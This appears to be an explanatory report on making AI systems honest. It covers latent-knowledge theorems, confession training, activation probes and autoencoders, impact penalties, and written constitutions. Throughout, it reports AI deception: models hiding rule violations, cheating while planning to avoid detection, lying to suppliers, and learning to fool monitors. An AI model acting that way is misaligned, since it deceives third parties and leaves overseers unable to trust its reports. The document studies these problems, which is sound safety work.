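In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. Circles represent facts about the world, squares represent an AI's decisions and a diamond represents its training reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision represents information the AI has when it decides.

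In their first example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. But sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning that they don't observe it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Whether the shopping assistant lied is also latent for the shopper, even though the assistant has a record of it.

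An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the AI's own best guess. Let Y be the fact in question and Pr_A the probabilities in the AI's model of the world. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes).

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful, because the referee lacks information. A referee can also be honest but not truthful because of a bad model of the world, for example by wrongly believing that perfect linesmen have taken bribes and overruling a correct call.

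Theorem 4.1 shows that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI observes enough to identify the right answer and is capable enough. The proof builds on a result by Richens and Everitt that an AI which performs almost perfectly under every change in its environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment. Once the model gives the truth a probability above one half, the AI's best guess is correct.

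Rewarding true answers would train an AI to be honest if the evaluator always knew the truth. In practice, evaluators have to reward answers that match their own best guess.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They call an AI robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward in every situation considered. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. This is because, when the most likely verdict is wrong, giving it gets more expected reward than giving the true answer.

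Suppose the assistant has lied, and the shopper scores its answer to "Did you lie to the seller?" The shopper sees a $60 receipt and thinks there is a 10% chance of a lie, so their best guess is that the assistant was honest. They give "no" 1 point and "yes" 0, which means the training rewards the assistant for denying the lie.

An auditor's random mistakes do less damage than a tendency to miss lies. An assistant that has lied might earn a point if its report matches the auditor's verdict. If the auditor checks the messages but gets one verdict in five wrong at random, admitting the lie earns 0.8 points on average and denying it earns 0.2. The auditor from the earlier example caught 30% of crude lies and 2% of subtle ones, so under that auditor denial earns an average of 0.7 points after a crude lie and 0.98 after a subtle one.

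Deducting k points for each denial that the auditor disproves would help with crude lies, since admitting one scores higher than denying it once k is above about 1.3. For subtle lies, k has to be above 48. But if the auditor also wrongly condemns 5% of honest purchases, an honest assistant scores higher by confessing to a lie it never told whenever k is above 18, so no penalty in this scheme produces honest answers about both subtle lies and honest purchases.

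Theorem 5.1 describes an ideal learner, so a real assistant that hasn't worked out when its evaluator makes mistakes may still answer honestly. The theorem also holds only if the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover an answer that helps the evaluator find the truth.

### When every training score is correct

A developer might avoid rewarding false denials by asking the AI about lies only after investigators have read every message and phoned every seller, so that every score in training is correct. Theorem 5.2 shows that this still doesn't guarantee honesty if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.

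The proof compares rewarding the AI for giving the answer most likely to be true with rewarding it for matching the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so training scores can't be used to tell which one the AI has learned. Outside training, the two goals favour different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong. For example, after release, the assistant might lie to a seller on an unrecorded phone call. If the shopper then asks whether it lied, an honest assistant says yes, while an evaluation simulator, which has learned to match the evaluator, says no.

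The theorem depends on training being indifferent between robustly capable AIs, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either one. They conclude that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but do not say that it will or how likely this is. Their abstract states the result more broadly, as showing that no training strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That sentence omits the indifference condition.

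Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, even when all of them score perfectly. An honest reporter doesn't need a model of its evaluator, which might make honesty easier to learn. But an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing may already be good at predicting what people will believe. A developer who could show that training reliably favours the honest reporter would avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Friedl and colleagues do not offer a method for doing so.

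*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers use evaluators of varying quality during training and tell the model how good the oversight is each time. After training, they would ask the model to respond as if an ideal evaluator were checking. They would hope that the model uses its knowledge to infer what such an evaluator would want. But it might instead respond as the best evaluator used in training would want, and the training examples alone may not rule this out.

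Friedl and colleagues also explain why ordinary incentives for honesty don't solve ELK. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. But a developer wants honest answers after training, when the assistant may receive no reward for giving them.

Their results also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same facts and mean the same things by their words. Even an honest assistant could answer "no" if it doesn't count a bluff about the shopper's budget as a lie.

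### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tested a method in which a model produces a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that a judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that admitting misconduct in it doesn't lower the main answer's score.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking using confession training. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of the time the model did a task and then reported whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. The rest of the time, it trained on the task as usual.

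If the shopping assistant's developer used this method, a lie would score 35 whether or not the assistant admitted it. The assistant would earn the same extra reward for an accurate report whether it wrote "I invented a quote" or "I broke no rules". It would have no reason to hide a lie, or to tell one just to have something to confess. But lying would still score higher than honest haggling, 35 to 20. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers comparing the method to an anonymous tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

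Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model confessed with an average probability of 74.3%, and at least half the time in 11 of 12 sets of tests. It broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases. These figures are consistent if 74.3% is a share of the cases where the model broke a rule and 4.4% is a share of all cases. If so, the 4.4% figure is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the model hid about a quarter of its violations.

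Another reason for optimism is that, according to The Decoder, the model's confessions became more accurate as it got better at tricking a weak judge with its main answers.

Confessions can also tell the judge where to look, an advantage that Theorem 5.1 leaves out. Suppose the assistant admits that it invented the quote in message 212. A judge who would have found that lie only 2% of the time can now check it in a minute and award the full point. A denial would earn slightly less, 0.98 on average, because the judge would catch it 2% of the time. By contrast, the auditor who ignored the assistant's answer gave an admission only 0.02 on average. Rewarding confessions that the judge can check is therefore one way to elicit evidence that only a wrongdoer has.

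The advantage disappears if nobody can check the admission. If the lie was told on an unrecorded call, a judge who accepts every confession will also reward false ones, while rejecting them all will reward denials. The developer must also avoid using confessions to lower the score for the purchase, because that would restore the 45-point penalty for admitting a lie. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that the experiments were relatively small and that OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that exposes misbehaviour but does not prevent it.

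### Looking inside the model

The impossibility result concerns training that depends only on an AI's behaviour. A developer who could tell what the AI believed could reward honesty directly, even when nobody knows the truth. Language models process text as long lists of numbers called activations, and several methods try to read a model's beliefs from them.

A model's activations often contain relevant information that raters cannot see. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models, which gave wrong answers in some contexts. Even in those contexts, linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, could recover the correct answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it as the model works.

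A developer who trains a probe on labelled lies faces a smaller version of the ELK problem. The probe might learn to detect lies in general, or only the kinds that the labellers could recognise. The results with quirky models suggest that probes can sometimes recover the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, but they don't guarantee that a probe will recognise a new kind of lie.

Other methods get the model to describe itself. *Split Personality Training* adds an "honest persona" to the model, which can use the model's internal states when it reports on them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares a model's activations on the training data that produced a hidden behaviour with its activations on neutral data. The difference gives a direction associated with the behaviour, which researchers can use to help the model describe it in plain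 language. This method requires the data that produced the behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that the assistant has learned to lie may not know which data to examine.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses neither labels nor suspect data. It trains two modified copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody has to judge whether a description is true, so an evaluator's blind spots don't enter the training directly. But the training doesn't explicitly reward accurate descriptions, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

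Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case close to the shopping example, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the method's descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection. The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected more often than it said that it was being tested. Signs of this suspicion appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned it, and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but less than 1% of the time in real conversations. This difference makes the descriptions more credible, because a tool that invented suspicion should have found it in real conversations too.

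Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the written descriptions identified the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had created it. An auditor with other tools succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In one case, the tool reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's internal reasoning the same way. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token negotiation would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers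 this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Using the readings

If a developer used these readings as a reward, scoring the assistant low whenever its activations suggest a lie, the assistant could learn to fool the tool. Any imperfect reward based on internal activity carries this risk. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries that rewarding harmless-looking descriptions would encourage models to satisfy the reader, making the descriptions less useful for audits.

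A safer way to use the descriptions is to decide which purchases to investigate. If a description suggests that the assistant invented a quote, an auditor can open the messages and phone the rival. The description may be wrong, but the auditor's finding doesn't depend on it. This puts less pressure on the assistant to hide its thinking than scoring the descriptions would. Some pressure remains if the developer then penalises the lies that the auditor confirms, because lies that leave no sign in the descriptions will go unpenalised more often.

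Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is moving towards practical uses of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating unwanted behaviour by Claude, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

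Lindsey sees urgency because models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. An auditor who relies on the shopping assistant's written reasoning may therefore find fewer lies in a later version, even if it lies just as often.

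## Can a reward cover harms that nobody listed or saw?

Audits, hindsight and confessions work only if somebody discovers the harm or the AI admits it. A developer could instead look for a reward that discourages harm in general, including harm that no rater sees. This is difficult because an AI that optimises a reward tends to sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out.

### What happens to the things a reward omits

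In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this for a simple model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

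Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squared scores at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the system starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

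| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Reward and value rise together at first, so a developer who checked early would see no problem. After the midpoint, reward keeps rising but value falls, ending lower than it started.

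If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher. This may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes overall value below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each further gain in revenue, for example, is worth less relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table the scores stop at zero, which limits the damage.

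For the shopping assistant, fair treatment of sellers is an attribute the reward omits. The theorem, which describes optimisation that never stops, is relevant only if the assistant can get lower prices by treating sellers worse. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in Vending-Bench without lying, so a capable agent can improve a great deal before it has to treat sellers worse to improve further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. In the example, this would freeze diversity and well-being at 7 and leave no room to raise revenue, although the designers would have been willing to trade some of each for revenue. It is also hard to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has listed.

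The other remedy is for the person to inspect the world at regular intervals, then change the reward or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the person can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately, since it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If it wastes nothing, the person can keep rewarding whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four scores reached 5, and then stop. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

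Regular inspection doesn't help with hidden side effects, because it works only if the person sees every attribute. A shopper who sees only prices would have no reason to change the reward. If the AI instead avoids changing any attribute the reward omits, the person doesn't need to see those attributes, but the AI must be able to detect when it is changing them.

### Unwritten terms

Employers have the same difficulty with contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that a complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, and some acts are impossible to observe or to prove in court.

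Contracts work reasonably well because courts and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. A person paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. If they broke it, they might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI needs a similar ability to consult the norms around it. They don't suggest programming in a community's norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

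Unwritten terms cover harms that nobody listed, but enforcing them usually requires somebody to discover the harm. A court can't award damages for a lie that the seller never finds out about. Guilt is an exception, since it can deter a person who is certain that nobody will know.

The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, also fills gaps in instructions. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, applies it to AI agents that shop online. A human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100 can choose the courier, but if they spend $150, they may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. Software can't pay damages or go to prison, so the threat of personal liability doesn't carry over directly as a deterrent.

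A human agent also owes loyalty to the person they represent. The same duty would protect the shopper from a different hidden side effect. An assistant with a $500 limit might find an item for $425 but buy it for $450 from a seller that has a deal with the assistant's maker, and the shopper would never learn of the cheaper offer. However, loyalty to the shopper doesn't protect the seller, and it could even encourage the assistant to lie to the seller. Riedl and Desai make an exception for illegal acts, which would rule out fraud but perhaps not every bluff.

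Riedl and Desai note that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and its user, whereas agency law also covers the third party. Under that law, an agent who doesn't disclose whom they represent can be personally liable for the deal, which encourages disclosure. If the shopping assistant had to identify the shopper, a seller who discovered a lie would know whom to complain to, and the complaint might give the developer feedback it would otherwise miss. Online shops already check a buyer's identity and ability to pay, and banks can reverse a mistaken purchase. But Riedl and Desai point out that an agent can negotiate and make promises before any of these checks, and the shopping assistant tells its lie at that stage.

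### Weaker incentives

Economists also suggest that when an employer can measure only part of a worker's job, it should reward that part less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing. Likewise, a fixed salary may be better for teachers than a bonus for test scores, because the bonus draws effort away from skills that tests don't measure.

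For an AI, simply halving every reward achieves nothing if training finds the highest-scoring policy, since a lie that scored more than honesty still does. It can help if the developer also limits how far training moves the AI from its starting behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses a policy that maximises

λ × expected reward − distance from the starting policy,

where λ represents the pressure to optimise and the distance is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. When there are only two options, the solution is

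odds of lying after training = odds before training × exp(λ × reward gap).

In the purchase example, a trusting shopper rated the lie 35 and honest haggling 20. If the assistant lies 1% of the time at first, it will lie about 4% of the time after training with λ = 0.1, 17% with λ = 0.2 and 80% with λ = 0.4. Lower pressure (a smaller λ) keeps the assistant mostly honest, but it also learns less about finding bargains. The work also proves that, under a mild condition, even a designer who can convey very little about what they want can do better than no training if they choose the reward and the pressure well.

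### Charging the AI for changing the world

An impact penalty is a term in the reward that charges the AI for changing the world, whether or not anyone listed the change as harmful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The number β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for an impact. It should be high enough that an agent walks around a vase rather than break it, but low enough that an agent asked for an omelette will still break eggs.

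If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent may prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, but this creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

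Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that step. To include delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would happen next in each case if it took no further action. Placing a vase on the belt therefore counts as breaking it, even though the vase breaks later.

They also needed a good measure of deviation. Asking only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the action has put out of reach:

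deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)).

Here R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). In one version, R is also lower for states that take longer to reach. If an action makes four out of ten previously reachable states unreachable, the deviation is 0.4.

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, uses a set of extra reward functions instead of states. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each one:

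deviation = average over extra rewards r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|,

where V_r(x) is the most that the agent could earn under r from x. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The extra rewards don't have to describe what people want. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated ones made agents act cautiously while still doing their tasks well in small grid-based games.

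Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in similar games, including one where an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, but a slightly longer one didn't. Agents that only checked whether they could return to the baseline took the unsafe route whichever baseline they used. With the step-by-step baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided this mistake and the problems with the sushi and the vase. The researchers regard this as a minimum requirement for a safe and useful agent, and don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

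### Would an impact penalty stop the lie?

These penalties work well for some hidden side effects. The agent that freed storage by deleting another team's file made many states unreachable, so a penalty could have discouraged the deletion even if no rater knew about the file. But a penalty only works if the agent can detect the change. Saisubramanian and colleagues list both methods as suitable for side effects that the AI can observe.

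The lie to the seller is different because, after sending a false quote, the assistant can still do almost everything it could do before. Relative reachability therefore hardly penalises it. Attainable utility would do no better if one of the extra rewards were the shopper's money. Compared with buying nothing, paying $60 changes the shopper's balance less than paying $80, so the penalty would be slightly smaller with the lie.

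Including the seller's money wouldn't help either, because an honest $60 purchase leaves each person with the same amount of money as a dishonest one. The purchases differ in what the seller believes and why the seller agreed to the price. A developer could add a reward for sellers having accurate beliefs, but that would mean listing the harm.

A penalty that includes delayed effects might discourage some lies. If the assistant predicts that the seller will discover a lie and refuse to deal with it again, the penalty would count the lost future purchases. If it predicts that the seller will never find out, there is no such loss to count, so the penalty would be weakest for the lies that are hardest to detect.

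### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. They replaced the extra rewards with AI overseers that score each action the agent is considering. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for a cautious default, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

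usefulness − λ × penalty.

In this formula, λ is the level of caution. After each step it changes by

η × (observed violation − α),

where α is the rate of violations that the developer will accept and η controls how quickly λ changes. Caution increases after a violation and decreases after a step with none.

They tested this on text adventures from the Machiavelli benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for a different ethical problem, such as dishonesty. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% without oversight to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average score dropped from 54 to 39.5.

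The method guarantees that the long-run rate of violations stays close to the target, but only if the system observes them. In that experiment η was 0.1, so at a target of 5%, every step without an observed violation lowered λ, the agent's level of caution, by 0.005. A hundred undetected lies would therefore lower it by 0.5, a large drop given that λ peaked at 0.82 on average. The guarantee allows for random errors in detecting violations, but not for consistently missing the same kind of lie.

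Other recent work penalises harms that the developer can identify in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did one another favours, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that showed agents the errors their earlier changes had caused. This seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out.

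Training with penalties also requires a reward for finishing the task. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained on penalties alone stopped completing tasks in every run, since doing nothing avoids all penalties. It recommends using the outcome as the main reward and adding penalties that a program can verify, along with credit for meeting requirements. The shopping assistant's developer could write a program that compares every quote the assistant mentions with the offers it has received. That would catch many invented quotes, but somebody would have to think of this kind of lie first.

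Developers can also label an agent's tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels such as "read-only" and "destructive", and guards that block actions that are hard to reverse. These could stop an agent from deleting files, but a tool's label can't distinguish honest emails from dishonest ones, because the agent sends both with the same tool.

### Clues in how people have left the world

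An AI might also learn what people care about from how they have left the world. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably been careful not to break it. A 2019 method by Shah and colleagues uses this idea, and Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it as suited to irreversible side effects that the AI can observe.

Suppose the vase would have had a 95% chance of surviving this long if people cared about it and a 20% chance if they didn't. By the ordinary rules of probability, an AI that started out undecided and then saw the vase intact should think it about 83% likely that they care (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). The AI can infer this without anyone rating anything or mentioning the vase.

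This works only if people's values have left a visible trace. A list of past sale prices would look much the same whether or not buyers objected to lying, so the assistant could learn little from it. It could learn more from consumer-protection laws, seller reviews and old correspondence. These might also show that many buyers bluff, and the assistant would then have to work out whether people approve of bluffing or merely put up with it.

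### Mistaking means for ends

Even for the things people do rate, the reward may not represent what they ultimately want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of serving more vegetables.

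People often choose a situation because of what they expect it to lead to, but common methods of learning rewards from choices treat the choice as evidence that the situation is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, standard reward learning gives each situation a reward equal to its expected future value, up to a constant.

They use an example with three states to show how much this can matter. In shopping terms, suppose that the true reward is −1 for each hour of haggling and 20 for a completed purchase, after which the assistant waits 48 hours on average for the next opportunity. If it haggles for an hour and buys, it earns 19 points every 50 hours, or 0.38 an hour. Now suppose that raters like to see haggling because it usually leads to a purchase, so the learned reward for an hour of haggling is +1 instead of −1. Under the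 learned reward, buying earns 21 points every 50 hours, or 0.42 an hour, but haggling forever earns 1 an hour. The assistant learns never to buy anything, so the shopper actually loses a point every hour.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible behaviour in this example, if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They suggest that the danger is greatest when people can't reach the real goal often but can easily repeat a step towards it. Similarly, in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had to climb a ladder on its way to a key stayed at the top of the ladder because its learned reward gave it points for being there. The researchers caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their exact definition of this confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

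A low price is also partly a means. The shopper wants money for other things and may want to keep buying from the same seller. An assistant that understood this might avoid a lie that could make the shopper lose a useful supplier. But if the shopper cares about honesty for its own sake, the assistant can't learn this from ratings of receipts, even by separating means from ends, because the shopper never compares a known lie with an honest purchase when rating them.

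### Writing the principle down

A developer who already knows that lying to sellers is wrong can write that down. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses in training its Claude models and which gives reasons for most of its guidance. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its description of desired behaviour, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

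Principles like these cover harms that nobody listed individually. "Do not deceive the other party" applies to a false quote, a made-up sales history and tricks that no one has thought of yet. But a grader that uses the principle to score the assistant's work can still judge only what it sees. If it sees only the receipt, it can't tell whether the assistant deceived anyone. Even if it reads the message "a rival has offered me half the price", it needs to know whether a rival made that offer.

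*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that a reward for outcomes needs a huge amount of information to be safe for a sufficiently capable AI, even if the developer derives the reward from a constitution. The amount is at least

(1 / p) × D,

where D roughly reflects how much information it takes to identify one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the AI might face, that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the designer needs many alternatives in case the first safe outcome turns out to be impossible. The work estimates that a coding agent might need millions or billions of them, each taking terabytes to describe.

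The theorem may not apply to a rule against lying, for two reasons. It covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, while a rule against lying judges the action itself. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of most others, but a general principle is meant to settle many cases at once. The researchers consider generalising across groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that this probably wouldn't solve the problem.

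The best defence of written principles is that the AI may adopt them and follow them even when no grader can see what it does. The principles would then restrain the AI as guilt restrains a human employee. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, partly because more capable models need judgement in situations that the instructions don't cover.

How much this helps depends on what the developer rewards afterwards. If teaching the principle reduces the assistant's starting rate of lying from 1% to 0.01%, the earlier formula implies that training on the shopper's ratings with λ = 0.4 raises the rate to about 4%, instead of the 80% it would reach from 1%. With λ = 0.8, it rises to about 94%. In this model, teaching a good principle can limit lying when the pressure from misleading rewards is moderate, but not when it is strong enough.

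There is some evidence that principles carry over to new situations. When Samyani and Jozdien trained for traits such as truthfulness, the training carried over to new areas, at least in one model. Explicit rules also reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests, but those rules were in the task instructions, so the models didn't have to remember them from training.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a more direct example, because Anthropic released it months after publishing the constitution. In Vending-Bench it refused to fix prices but still lied to suppliers. Those tests can't show whether it would have lied more without the constitution, since Andon Labs had no otherwise identical model to compare it with.
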